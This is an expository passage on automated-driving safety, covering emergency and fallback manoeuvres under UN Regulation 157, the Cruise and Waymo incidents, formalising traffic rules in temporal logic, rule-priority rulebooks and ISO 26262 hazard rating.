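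UN Regulation 157 defines an imminent collision risk as the risk of a collision that the car cannot avoid by braking at less than 5 m/s². The car must then carry out an emergency manoeuvre, with full braking if necessary. Any braking above 5 m/s² that the system commands also counts as an emergency manoeuvre.

Once its brakes act, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 40 m to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s², and 25 m at 8 m/s², which is close to full braking on a good dry road. If a stationary obstacle is more than 40 m ahead at that point, ordinary braking is enough. Between 40 m and 25 m, only emergency braking stops the car in time. Below 25 m, the car has to steer around the obstacle or hit it at a lower speed.

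The system must first detect the object and work out that its path will meet the vehicle's, but it doesn't have to identify the object. After a collision, for example, Cruise's robotaxis treated small objects they could not classify the same way as pedestrians, according to an investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

The choice between braking and swerving depends mainly on speed. A car that moves sideways and straightens up again needs

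time to swerve = 2 × √(sideways distance / sideways acceleration)

Swerving 2 m sideways at 5 m/s² takes a car 1.26 s. At 10 m/s, the car travels 13 m in that time, but it could stop in 6 m. At 20 m/s, swerving and stopping each take about 25 m. At 30 m/s, swerving takes 38 m and stopping takes 56 m, so a car on a motorway can sometimes steer around something it could not stop for.

Swerving is still riskier than braking. The next lane may be occupied, and a pedestrian may step the same way as the car. Braking reduces the speed of a crash even when it can't prevent one, while a car that swerves without braking hits at nearly full speed. Regulation 157 therefore allows a swerve across a lane marking only if it is at least as safe as braking and the sensors cover the front, side and rear well enough for the system to judge this. The swerve must not cause another collision or force a driver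 in the next lane to brake harder than they can manage. The system should also avoid such swerves when the danger was within sensor range before it became urgent, because it should have slowed down earlier.

The regulation requires a car travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in full view at 5 km/h or less. Above 60 km/h, the car only has to have strategies to reduce the chance of a collision.

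When the car cannot avoid a crash, braking still reduces the harm:

impact speed = √(speed² − 2 × deceleration × distance left)

A car travelling at 15 m/s that starts braking at 8 m/s² when it is 12 m from a pedestrian hits the person at 5.7 m/s (21 km/h). If it starts braking 0.2 s later, it has only 9 m left and hits the person at 9 m/s (32 km/h), with about two and a half times the energy. Because braking lowers the impact speed, the system must keep braking even when it calculates that a crash is certain. Under Regulation 157, it may end an emergency manoeuvre only when the risk has gone or the driver switches the system off.

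### The cost of false alarms

A system that brakes hard at the first hint of an obstacle will sometimes brake when nothing is there. Suppose it checks for obstacles ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour, and falsely detects one in every million checks. Each car would then make a false emergency stop about every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 4,000 cars that each drove ten hours a day would make more than 1,400 false stops a day.

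Developers can cut the number of false alarms by requiring several sensor readings in a row to agree, but the delay makes some real collisions worse. Waiting for two more readings takes 0.2 s, which raised the impact speed from 21 to 32 km/h in the example above.

A false alarm usually poses the most risk to people in the vehicle behind, and how quickly the system corrects it can matter more than whether it happens at all. Suppose both vehicles travel at 30 m/s, 30 m apart, and the driver behind takes 1.5 s to respond. If the automated car brakes at 8 m/s² all the way to a stop, the driver behind must brake at almost 11 m/s² to avoid a collision, which is more than most cars can manage. If the automated car releases the brakes after half a second, it has lost only 4 m/s. The gap is still 25 m when the driver behind responds, and gentle braking is enough.

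A car can also brake moderately when it first detects a possible obstacle, then fully once later readings confirm it. Like gradual braking, this warns the driver behind, and it adds little risk for a pedestrian who is really there. When the object could be a person, the system should lean towards braking, because a pedestrian struck at speed is usually hurt much worse than people in a car hit from behind.

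### From the request to the controlled stop

A fallback can begin when a sensor or computer fails, the weather gets worse than the ODD allows, lane markings disappear, or the car reaches the end of the stretch of road it can handle. Under Regulation 157, the system first prompts the driver to take over. It must also do so if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

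The system keeps driving while it waits for the driver to respond. It must strengthen the warning no later than 4 s after the request, for example by vibrating the seat. If the driver still does not respond, the system begins a minimum risk manoeuvre at least 10 s after the request. It may begin the manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure, such as a loss of electrical power or a brake fault.

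During the manoeuvre the system turns on the hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4.0 m/s². It may brake harder after a severe failure, or briefly to alert the driver. At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 m during the 10 s wait and another 163 m while it brakes. The regulation requires the car to be able to stop before a planned event if the driver does not respond, so a system that has to hand over before a motorway exit must request the handover more than half a kilometre ahead.

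After a minimum risk manoeuvre, the car may not move off without manual input, and the driver must restart the vehicle before using the system again. After an emergency manoeuvre, the car may drive off by itself. This is convenient if a dog ran across the road and is gone, but dangerous if the car has hit someone. The regulation separately requires the system to follow national traffic law, for example by stopping, after any collision that a competent and careful driver would have noticed.

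A driverless taxi must reach a safe stop by itself, even when the fault is in the equipment it needs for stopping.

### Backup brakes, steering and power

Carmakers deal with such faults by duplicating equipment. A car may have two brake controllers, two sets of windings in the steering motor, two power supplies, and a second computer that can at least stop the car. Duplication helps less if both units can fail together.

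Suppose a brake controller fails once in 100,000 hours and its backup is equally reliable. If the car tests the backup once every ten hours, a failed backup goes unnoticed for about five hours on average. The chance that the backup has already failed when the main unit fails is about 5 in 100,000, so the car loses both about once in two billion hours. In a fleet of 4,000 cars driving ten hours a day, this would happen about once in 140 years.

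If one in a hundred failures of the main system also disables the backup, perhaps because both share a fuse or a software error, the car loses both once in ten million hours. Across the same fleet, that would happen about three times in two years. A more reliable controller would then help less than a separate power supply. Regulation 157 requires continuous self-checks for failures, which shorten the time a failed backup can go unnoticed but don't prevent a shared fuse from disabling both systems.

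Cruise ranked its failures by how well the car could still drive. Its scheme had five degraded states.

| State | What has failed | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault that needs service | Keeps working until the end of the day |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Completes its trip, under tighter limits if needed, and returns to the depot |
| 3 | A fault that degrades its driving | Pulls over at the side of the road |
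| 4 | Part of the main driving system | Slows gradually on the backup system and steers clear of places such as junctions |
| 5 | All of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

The scheme avoids stranding a car over a minor fault, but cars with the most serious faults stop in the least safe places because they can no longer reach safer ones.

### Where to stop, and what to call it

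A car in a minimal risk condition is not always at minimal risk. Koopman points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the standard definition requires only a reduced risk, so a car stopped across a railway line could arguably meet it. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguished the condition a system can attain, given its own limits, from the condition people should expect of it. If a car has room to reach the hard shoulder but its software cannot change lanes, stopping in its lane is the best it can attain but less than people should expect.

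The UN rules of 2026 use the term "mitigated risk condition" instead. The change was still under way in May, when an amendment summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one of the draft's tables. The new wording is more accurate, since stopping reduces the risk without necessarily minimising it, but it sets no higher standard for the stop.

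Under draft UNECE guidance, the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, possibly with its hazard lights flashing. Examples in the guidance include stopping in lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway and driving to the nearest parking spot, but the rules don't prescribe any of them. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), from the standards body SAE, proposes text requiring every system to aim for a safe and lawful place, whether or not a human is there to take over.

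Stopping in lane is the quickest option and needs the least working equipment. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) covers the two simplest versions, a straight stop and a stop within the lane. But in a lane that carries 1,500 vehicles an hour, a car that waits 20 minutes for recovery forces 500 of them to stop or steer around it. At night or beyond a crest, a single driver who notices the stopped car too late can cause a serious crash.

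Stopping on the shoulder takes the car out of traffic, but the car has to change lanes to get there, possibly with damaged sensors. Regulation 157 allows systems to drive above 60 km/h only if they can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre. They must normally wait 3 s after the manoeuvre begins before starting the lane change. China's new standard, GB 44721:2026, also requires level 3 systems to be able to change lanes in this situation, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

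A car park or quiet side street is usually the best place to stop, but it takes the longest to reach. At 60 km/h, a car needs two minutes to reach an exit 2 km away. Driving on for that long is reasonable if one of several cameras has failed and the rest cover its view, but a poor choice if the car has lost its main brakes and depends on the backup.

SAE's *ADS* (2026) noted in April that the draft UN text did not require manufacturers to tell regulators when a car's fallback left it stopped in an unsafe place, or when the car had conflicts with other road users on the way there. A car could therefore block a junction and still count as having completed its fallback.

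### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

In San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit and dragged her. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the crash. The times below come from the two firms' reports, partly as Koopman pieced them together, and are measured from when the robotaxi hit her.

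| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The robotaxi's forecasts put the woman and the Nissan on colliding paths, but its software does not consider that they might collide |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane 6.6 m ahead of it, while it is travelling at 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It stops |
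| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest after dragging her about 6 m |

Sources disagree about whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her. Koopman reads Exponent's analysis as showing that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have prevented contact. Exponent itself concludes, in its summary in the report from Cruise, that the collision may not have been avoidable. A small difference in response time could have determined whether the car hit her. At 18.4 mph, a car that responded in 0.2 s would have needed to brake at about 7 m/s², which is possible on a dry road, while one that took 0.4 s would have needed more than 10 m/s². A human driver who took 1.5 s to respond would have hit her before braking.

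The robotaxi had a better chance of stopping in time two seconds earlier, when the Nissan hit the pedestrian. If the robotaxi had responded to that impact within half a second and braked at 5 m/s², it would have stopped about 13 m short of where it hit her. Exponent doubts in its summary that even responding to the Nissan's impact would have helped, which is hard to reconcile with these times. A cautious driver who sees a car hit somebody in the next lane will brake without working out where the person will land, but the software was not doing this.

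The second movement was the worse failure. The software used tracking data from just before impact to work out which part of the car had hit the woman. By then the lidar detected little of her except a raised leg on the side nearer the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact. It responded to side impacts by pulling over, but would have kept the car where it was after a frontal impact. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it tried to move further.

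The woman's legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software did not recognise them as part of a person. The drag ended because her body resisted the car's motion and made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault. It then entered a degraded state and stopped the car. Otherwise, according to Koopman, the car might have dragged her for up to 30 m.

Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the crash. The missing objective was to stay still after a collision until the system or a person had located everyone. In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator, Cruise described the defect as pulling over after some collisions when the car should have stayed where it was. Koopman recommends that the car wait briefly for remote staff before it moves after a collision. He also suspects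 that public criticism of stalled robotaxis encouraged Cruise to clear the road quickly.

### What remote staff may do

Staff at Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona connected to the car within 5 s of the impact, when it was already pulling over. They could see and hear what had happened but had no time to prevent it. Remote staff are useful for decisions that can wait, but emergency braking must never depend on them.

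The European Commission's rules limit what remote staff may do. They may request a safe stop, confirm a manoeuvre, change the route or stopping points, and help passengers. After a fallback, they may also ask the system to move the stopped car to a better place nearby, at no more than 6 km/h. The system still does the driving and must make the move safely. At 6 km/h, clearing 50 m of road takes half a minute. Cruise's car reached about 12 km/h, twice that limit, while it dragged the woman.

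Draft UN guidance, as summarised by UNECE, similarly allows people to support tactical decisions while the system performs the whole driving task. Remote staff may therefore confirm that a car can pass a parked lorry, but they may not steer it past. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working group listed remote assistance as a subject that the first version does not address, so detailed rules are still to come.

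Staff also need clear duties after a crash. Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise called the emergency services, although remote staff knew that the car had hit a pedestrian. A bystander called two minutes after the crash. When rescuers arrived, they used the car's link to the remote centre to ask staff to keep the car still.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many sent requests at once that a backlog formed and some cars waited in traffic. Axios' *Power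 outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks.

A small shortage of staff can cause long waits. Suppose 20 people each take 30 s to answer a request, so that together they handle 40 requests a minute. If 50 requests arrive each minute, 300 cars will be waiting after half an hour, and a new request will wait seven and a half minutes for an answer. Each car waiting at a junction also holds up other cars, which may then need help themselves.

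The Voice of San Francisco counts almost 1,600 stoppages. SFCTA, the county transport authority, gives a similar figure for the number of robotaxis that stalled, but a count of stoppages is more plausible because one car can stall several times. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

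Each car followed a cautious rule that works when only a few cars need help. No objective required a fallback that works when the whole fleet needs help at once and nobody answers. A car could, for example, pull out of the junction after a set wait, or proceed as at a four-way stop if its own sensors showed the way was clear. The shared fuse in the brake example creates the same problem, because a single cause disables every backup at once.

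During the power cut, Waymo paused its service, told the cars to park and brought them back to its depots in waves. It then began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. It also said it would revise its confirmation rules, emergency plans and training for first responders. The information about power cuts should reduce the number of confirmation requests, but it may not reach a car that has lost its mobile connection, so the car also needs a safe way to act alone.

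Waymo cars idling in San Francisco's holiday gridlock on 4 July 2026 ran out of charge and blocked streets for hours, according to Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*. A car without power cannot carry out any fallback, so each car has to leave for a parking place while it still has enough charge to get there, plus a margin for traffic. Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked California for statewide standards on how driverless cars operate during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

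## Traffic law, police instructions and conflicts between rules

A car can keep a safe distance at all times and still break the law, for example by passing on the wrong side. Legislators wrote traffic law for people, who fill its gaps with common sense. An automated driving system (ADS) needs each rule in a form that software can test. It also needs a method for choosing what to do when two rules conflict or when a police officer's instructions override them.

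### From legal wording to a formula

German law allows drivers to overtake only on the left. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) translated this and other rules for dual carriageways into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. They split each rule into a condition and a requirement, wrote any exceptions into the condition, and broke the result into simple statements that are true or false at any moment.

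The statute doesn't define overtaking, but German courts have ruled that passing a vehicle is enough, even without a change of lane. Drivers may pass on the right in a lane that branches off, in an acceleration lane, in dense traffic, and in built-up areas except on motorways. With these exceptions, the rule becomes

G( ¬diverging lane ∧ ¬acceleration lane ∧ ¬dense traffic ∧ (¬built-up area ∨ motorway) → ¬passes on right )

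passes on right = behind ∧ X( behind U ( to the right U in front ) )

G means "at every moment", X "at the next moment" and U "until". The other symbols stand for "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). The second line describes a car that stays behind another vehicle until it is to that vehicle's right, then stays to its right until it is in front.

A computer can check this formula against a recorded drive at each time step. If a car on a quiet motorway passes a lorry on the right, the condition is true but the requirement is not met, so the computer reports a violation. In an acceleration lane the condition is false, so passing on the right is legal. The law also lets cars in a deceleration lane pass slow traffic "at a moderate speed", but the formula has no separate term for this exception.

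### Words without numbers

The statute doesn't specify how many vehicles make traffic dense, so Esterle and colleagues chose eight or more within 20 m. Under this threshold, passing on the right is a violation with seven vehicles in range and legal with eight. The law also requires an overtaking car to be "substantially" faster than the other vehicle. A court had set the minimum difference for lorries at 10 km/h, and the researchers used the same figure for cars because they had no other.

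Engineers can turn the same traffic rule into very different formulas. For the German rule on following distance, *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* uses a three-second gap, which is 90 m at 30 m/s. *SanDRA* (2025), which checks a language model's driving decisions against formal rules, calculates the gap from reaction time and the two cars' braking distances. If both cars travel at 30 m/s and brake equally hard, a reaction time of 1 s gives a gap of only 30 m. Under those conditions, a car 60 m behind another would satisfy *SanDRA*'s formula but violate the three-second rule.

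The same German rule applies only "as a rule". A German Aerospace Center paper in Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer's *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) splits it into a condition that every lawful gap must meet and a stricter one that is always enough to make a gap lawful. A person must still judge whether a gap that meets only the first condition is lawful.

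Phrases such as "unless necessary" and "without good reason" are harder to formalize because they refer to an open list of circumstances. German drivers may not impede traffic by driving slowly "without good reason". An engineer can write this as "¬good reason", but somebody then has to list the good reasons. If the list omits thick smoke, the check wrongly flags a car that slows down for it as breaking the rule. If any doubt about the road ahead counts as a good reason, a car can drive slowly everywhere without breaking the rule.

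Recorded traffic can help somewhat in choosing values. When Esterle and colleagues applied their formulas to drivers at merges, German drivers were too close to the vehicle ahead about 8% of the time and Chinese drivers about 4%. Roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind. Some of these drivers probably drove badly, but the formula, with its assumed reaction time of 1 s, may also be stricter than a court would be.

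### Language models as translators

Formalising a whole traffic code by hand takes experts in both law and logic a long time, so researchers have tried language models. In *TR2MTL*, Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024) gave GPT-4 two worked examples and asked it to translate traffic rules into temporal logic. It got 72.91% right when the examples spelled out the reasoning and 43.75% when they didn't. Wrong logical connectives were the most common error, and they can be hard to notice. For example, one rule requires drivers to give way to certain road users "at roundabouts and crossroads", and the formula needs "or" in place of "and". A car is never at both at once, so a formula with "and" would never apply, and every drive would pass the check.

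Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, tested how well GPT-4.1 could translate into logic 20 rules that German courts had derived from a single road marking, the solid white line. It translated 12 correctly from ordinary language and 11 from a simplified legal English. When prompted to identify the roles, describe the scene and then write the logic, it got 15 right. All three methods failed on a rule that forbids drivers to begin overtaking where the lane is too narrow to pass without crossing the line. The model also left phrases such as "reasonable distance" undefined and did not consistently specify which of two conflicting rules took priority.

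A car must also find the rules that apply to the scene in front of it. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, matched 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law to 227 features of traffic scenes, such as T-junctions and roadworks. Their method found 95% of the correct matches, and 76% of the matches it proposed were correct. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.804, compared with 0.513 for the best alternative. Missed matches matter more for safety than incorrect ones, although an irrelevant rule can make a car stop for no reason.

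Newer models would probably make fewer errors. But even a perfect translation would lack any number that the law leaves out, so a legislator, a court or an engineer would still have to choose it.

### Ranking the rules

Some rules conflict even when each is clear. On German motorways, traffic on the main carriageway has right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers must let others merge in turn. Esterle and colleagues point out that the law doesn't make the second rule an exception to the first. When cars collide at such a merge, courts often divide the blame.

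In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) proposed a general method for handling conflicts between rules, which they used in nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule is a function that scores how much a possible outcome violates it, with zero meaning compliance. For a speed limit, the score might be the number of seconds the car spends above it. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less.

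Many planners compare possible actions by adding up penalties. If a planner assigns 1,000 points to a minor collision and one point to each second of delay, it will choose the collision over a delay of 17 minutes. A planner that uses a rulebook ranking collisions above delay will choose any length of delay over a collision.

A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example. The manufacturer may then decide between them.

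### A van and a solid line

Suppose a parked van takes up 2 m of a 3.5 m lane, and the lane's other edge is marked with a solid line. The automated car is 1.9 m wide, so it can't pass without crossing the line. It has four options.

| Option | Conflict with oncoming car | Clearance below 1 m | Distance over the line | Still blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the van | no | none | 0 m | yes |
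| Pass at once | yes | none | 1.4 m | no |
| Wait for a gap, pass 0.5 m from the van | no | 0.5 m short | 0.9 m | no |
| Wait for a gap, pass 1 m from the van | no | none | 1.4 m | no |

Every sensible rulebook puts the conflict with oncoming traffic first, which rules out passing at once. The order of the other three rules determines what the car does:

- With clearance first, then blockage, then the line, the car waits for a gap and passes 1 m from the van.
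- With clearance first, then the line, then blockage, it stays behind the van until the van leaves.
- With blockage first, then the line, then clearance, it waits for a gap and passes only 0.5 m from the van.

Censi and colleagues obtained similar results on their test car. When clearance ranked above lane keeping, the car's planned path crossed the lane boundary to leave room beside a stationary vehicle. When lane keeping ranked above clearance, the path stayed in the lane and passed closer to the vehicle.

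A drawback of strict ranking is that the smallest violation of a higher rule outweighs any violation of a lower one. Under the last order, a car with more paths to choose from would pass as close to the van as the rule against collisions allowed, just to reduce its line crossing by a few centimetres. If the blockage rule were measured in seconds of delay, the car would cross a solid line to avoid spending one more second behind a slow cyclist. Engineers therefore have to choose each rule's threshold as carefully as its rank.

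The law may not allow the car to pass. In the German rules that Zin and colleagues used, a driver may cross a solid line only in exceptional cases, and passing a vehicle that has stopped to turn left is not one of them. The car would have to distinguish a van that is waiting to turn from one that has broken down. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) also discusses the defence of necessity, which excuses breaking a rule to prevent a greater harm. That defence fits swerving around a child better than passing a van.

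### Who sets the order

Whoever ranks the rules decides who bears the risk. In one experiment by Censi and colleagues, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead of an autonomous car, one in each lane, making a collision unavoidable. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When avoiding collisions that would be its fault took priority, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle there at a higher speed. A company has a financial interest in the second ranking, but the people in both vehicles would be better off with the first.

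Censi and colleagues agree that engineers should not make such choices. They want regulators to rank the rules on safety and liability after a public debate, and manufacturers to settle the rest. In similar guidance from 2016, the US transport department called for developers to resolve conflicts between safety, mobility and legality transparently, with input from regulators, passengers and vulnerable road users (quoted in Schmitt, 2016, *Will US DOT's Self-Driving Car Rules Make Streets Safe*). Ranking the rules is a large but manageable task. nuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ranked groups.

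Other road users can't see a car's rulebook, so they may not know whether it will wait behind the van or pull out. The order of the rules may also change with the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios with ranked rules, lets an ambulance on duty put progress above keeping to its side of the road. It also includes a group of rules meant to make the car's behaviour easier to predict. Such a rule might require the car to signal and pause before it crosses the line.

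Too much predictability can also cause trouble. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* predicts that once people learn that robotaxis always yield, pedestrians will step out in front of them and delivery drivers will double-park in their way. No measurements support this forecast, but the incentive is real. A city could reduce it by fining drivers who double-park, which would be a much better remedy than ranking a robotaxi's progress above a pedestrian's safety.

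### People who override signs

A police officer at a junction can wave cars through a red light. Under German law, an officer's signals take precedence over all other traffic rules but don't release drivers from their duty of care. In a rulebook, these signals would rank below the safety of people and above signs, lights and lane markings.

It is hard for an autonomous car to recognise a traffic instruction and decide whether the person giving it has the authority to do so. A reflective vest doesn't prove authority, because anyone can buy one. The car can still stop when a stranger signals it to, because a brief stop does little harm. It needs better evidence, such as a marked police car or confirmation from remote staff, before it follows someone's signal to drive through a red light.

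In April 2026 Britain proposed guidance for the UN rules on how automated driving systems (ADS) should respond to instructions from "road safety agents". According to GlobalAutoRegs, an ADS must have strategies to detect and respond to instructions such as to pull over, give way, avoid a road or not overtake. The instructions may come through lights, sirens, audio messages or written signs. Some systems may hand control to a person in the car. Manufacturers may also rely on remote staff or let the agent drive.

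Those last two options shift part of the work to other people. Remote help can be slow, as it was in the San Francisco power cut, and an officer can't drive a car that has no steering wheel. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, objected in July 2026 that emergency crews are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off" (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026).

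The UN rules also forbid an ADS to disrupt traffic unreasonably. According to a British revision of the guidance, normal interaction is still allowed, even if others have to adjust their speed. For example, the car may join a motorway from a slip road, slow for traffic lights or wait to turn across oncoming traffic. Waiting ten seconds behind the van is clearly acceptable by these examples, but they set no limit beyond which a longer wait becomes unreasonable.

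### Stopped school buses

American states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. In Texas, they must wait until the bus moves, its driver waves them on or the signals go off:

G( stopped bus with signals on → stop U ( bus moves ∨ bus driver waves ∨ signals off ) )

The rule on stopping for school buses has few vague words, but Waymo's cars repeatedly broke it. In September 2025 one drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta while children were getting off, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. By late November the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while buses were picking up and dropping off children, but the company declined.

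In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles, which it had already updated by 17 November. The school district reported further violations after the update, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry in January 2026. A pause during school journeys would have protected children while engineers tested the repair, but the cars kept driving near school buses with software that had not yet been shown to work.

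### The Highway 101 closure

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). On Interstate 280, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars during a traffic break, in which officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. The UN list includes an instruction not to overtake, but here the officers gave it mainly by the way they drove.

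California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. The order covers Waymo's permits for carrying passengers and for driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (MyNewsLA, 2026). Waymo said the incidents near the Highway 101 site had caused no collisions or injuries. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company also paused freeway driving in Phoenix, Miami, Austin and its two Californian freeway markets.

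It was the second such halt of the year. By July, Waymo had recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service after cars drove through construction zones at speed.

A simple formula shows how a car might follow a rule about roadworks and still go wrong. *Pointwise-in-Time Explanation for Linear Temporal Logic Rules* (2023) includes this example:

G( construction zone → reduced speed U leave zone )

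A car that obeyed only a rule to slow down at roadworks could still enter a closed lane slowly. It needs a separate rule against entering closed lanes, and both rules work only if the car recognises the cones, signs and parked trucks that mark the site. The freeway ban keeps Waymo's cars from entering closed lanes at freeway speeds, but they can still encounter closed lanes on city streets.

### Who gets the ticket

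A traffic ticket normally names the driver, but a driverless car has none. Texas law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator for traffic offences. In California, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025 but had nobody to cite. Since July 2026, Californian officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the DMV. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself, and makes a company answerable to the regulator.

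San Francisco gave Waymo cars 589 parking tickets in 2024, so robotaxis can be ticketed for parking in at least part of California. Streetsblog's opinion piece *We Must Price and Manage The Curb* (2026) complains that robotaxis in Los Angeles occupy metered spaces where they "can't be ticketed".

Fines are a weak deterrent for a large fleet. If the fine for illegally passing a school bus is $300, 20 violations cost $6,000, which is trivial for a company with thousands of cars. A human driver may learn from one ticket, but every car with the same software can repeat the error until engineers correct it. Permit restrictions, like those California imposed in November, give a company a much stronger reason to find the fault.

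### Federal requirements for behaviour

In the United States, the federal government has traditionally regulated vehicles, states have licensed drivers and local governments have regulated the use of roads, according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026). An ADS is both vehicle and driver, so this division no longer works well.

In July 2026 Morrison said that NHTSA was developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. The agency plans to first ask the public and industry which "behavioral competencies" the cars need and how to test them. It aims to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Morrison wants objective standards, so that a manufacturer can know "with certainty" whether its vehicle complies.

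Certainty for manufacturers requires fixed tests, but software can pass fixed tests without having the general skill. NHTSA could reduce this problem by publishing the standard but varying the test conditions, such as a school bus's position, the light and the traffic, without announcing the combinations in advance.

A bill in Congress, already approved by a House committee, would override much state regulation of automated driving, according to Vital City. Depending on its final wording, the bill could limit a state's power to bar a fleet from its freeways, as California did six days after the cars entered the closure.

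## From hazard analysis to a safety case

Rules about gaps, bends and school buses describe what a car should do. To show that a car follows them reliably enough, its maker starts by identifying the ways the car could hurt someone. Engineers rate each hazard, set a requirement for each serious one and design the car to meet those requirements. They then write a safety case, which explains why people should believe the car meets them. Hard braking without cause on a motorway is a good worked example, because a broken part, a misread road sign or a badly trained neural network can each produce it.

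### Rating the hazard

ISO 26262 is the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, which concerns harm from malfunctioning electronics and software. Its hazard analysis pairs each malfunction with a driving situation and rates the pair on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently) and measures how often the car is in that situation.
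- Controllability runs from C0 (easy to control) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control) and measures how well people could still avoid the harm.

The three ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), engineers can find the level by adding the numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough. The level sets how much care the maker must take to keep the chance of the malfunction low, but that chance is not part of the sum.

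False braking on a motorway is rated S3, because a lorry may run into the car at high speed, and E4, because another vehicle is often close behind. Controllability depends on how long the braking lasts. The table extends the earlier example of a false emergency stop. Both vehicles start at 30 m/s, the braking is at 8 m/s², and the driver behind responds after 1.5 s. Once the false braking ends, the automated car holds its reduced speed.

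| Duration of false braking | Braking needed from 30 m behind | Braking needed from 15 m behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.3 m/s² | 0.8 m/s² |
| 1.0 s | 1.5 m/s² | 4.6 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 3.4 m/s² | 12 m/s² |
| Until the car stops | 10.9 m/s² | 20 m/s² |

Almost any driver can cope with half a second of false braking, so it rates C1 and ASIL B. Few cars can brake at more than about 10 m/s², so a false stop rates C3 and ASIL D. The engineers can now write a safety goal, which is a top-level requirement for the whole vehicle:

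*On a motorway, the car must not brake harder than 4 m/s² for longer than 0.5 s unless it has to avoid a collision or carry out a fallback. (ASIL D)*

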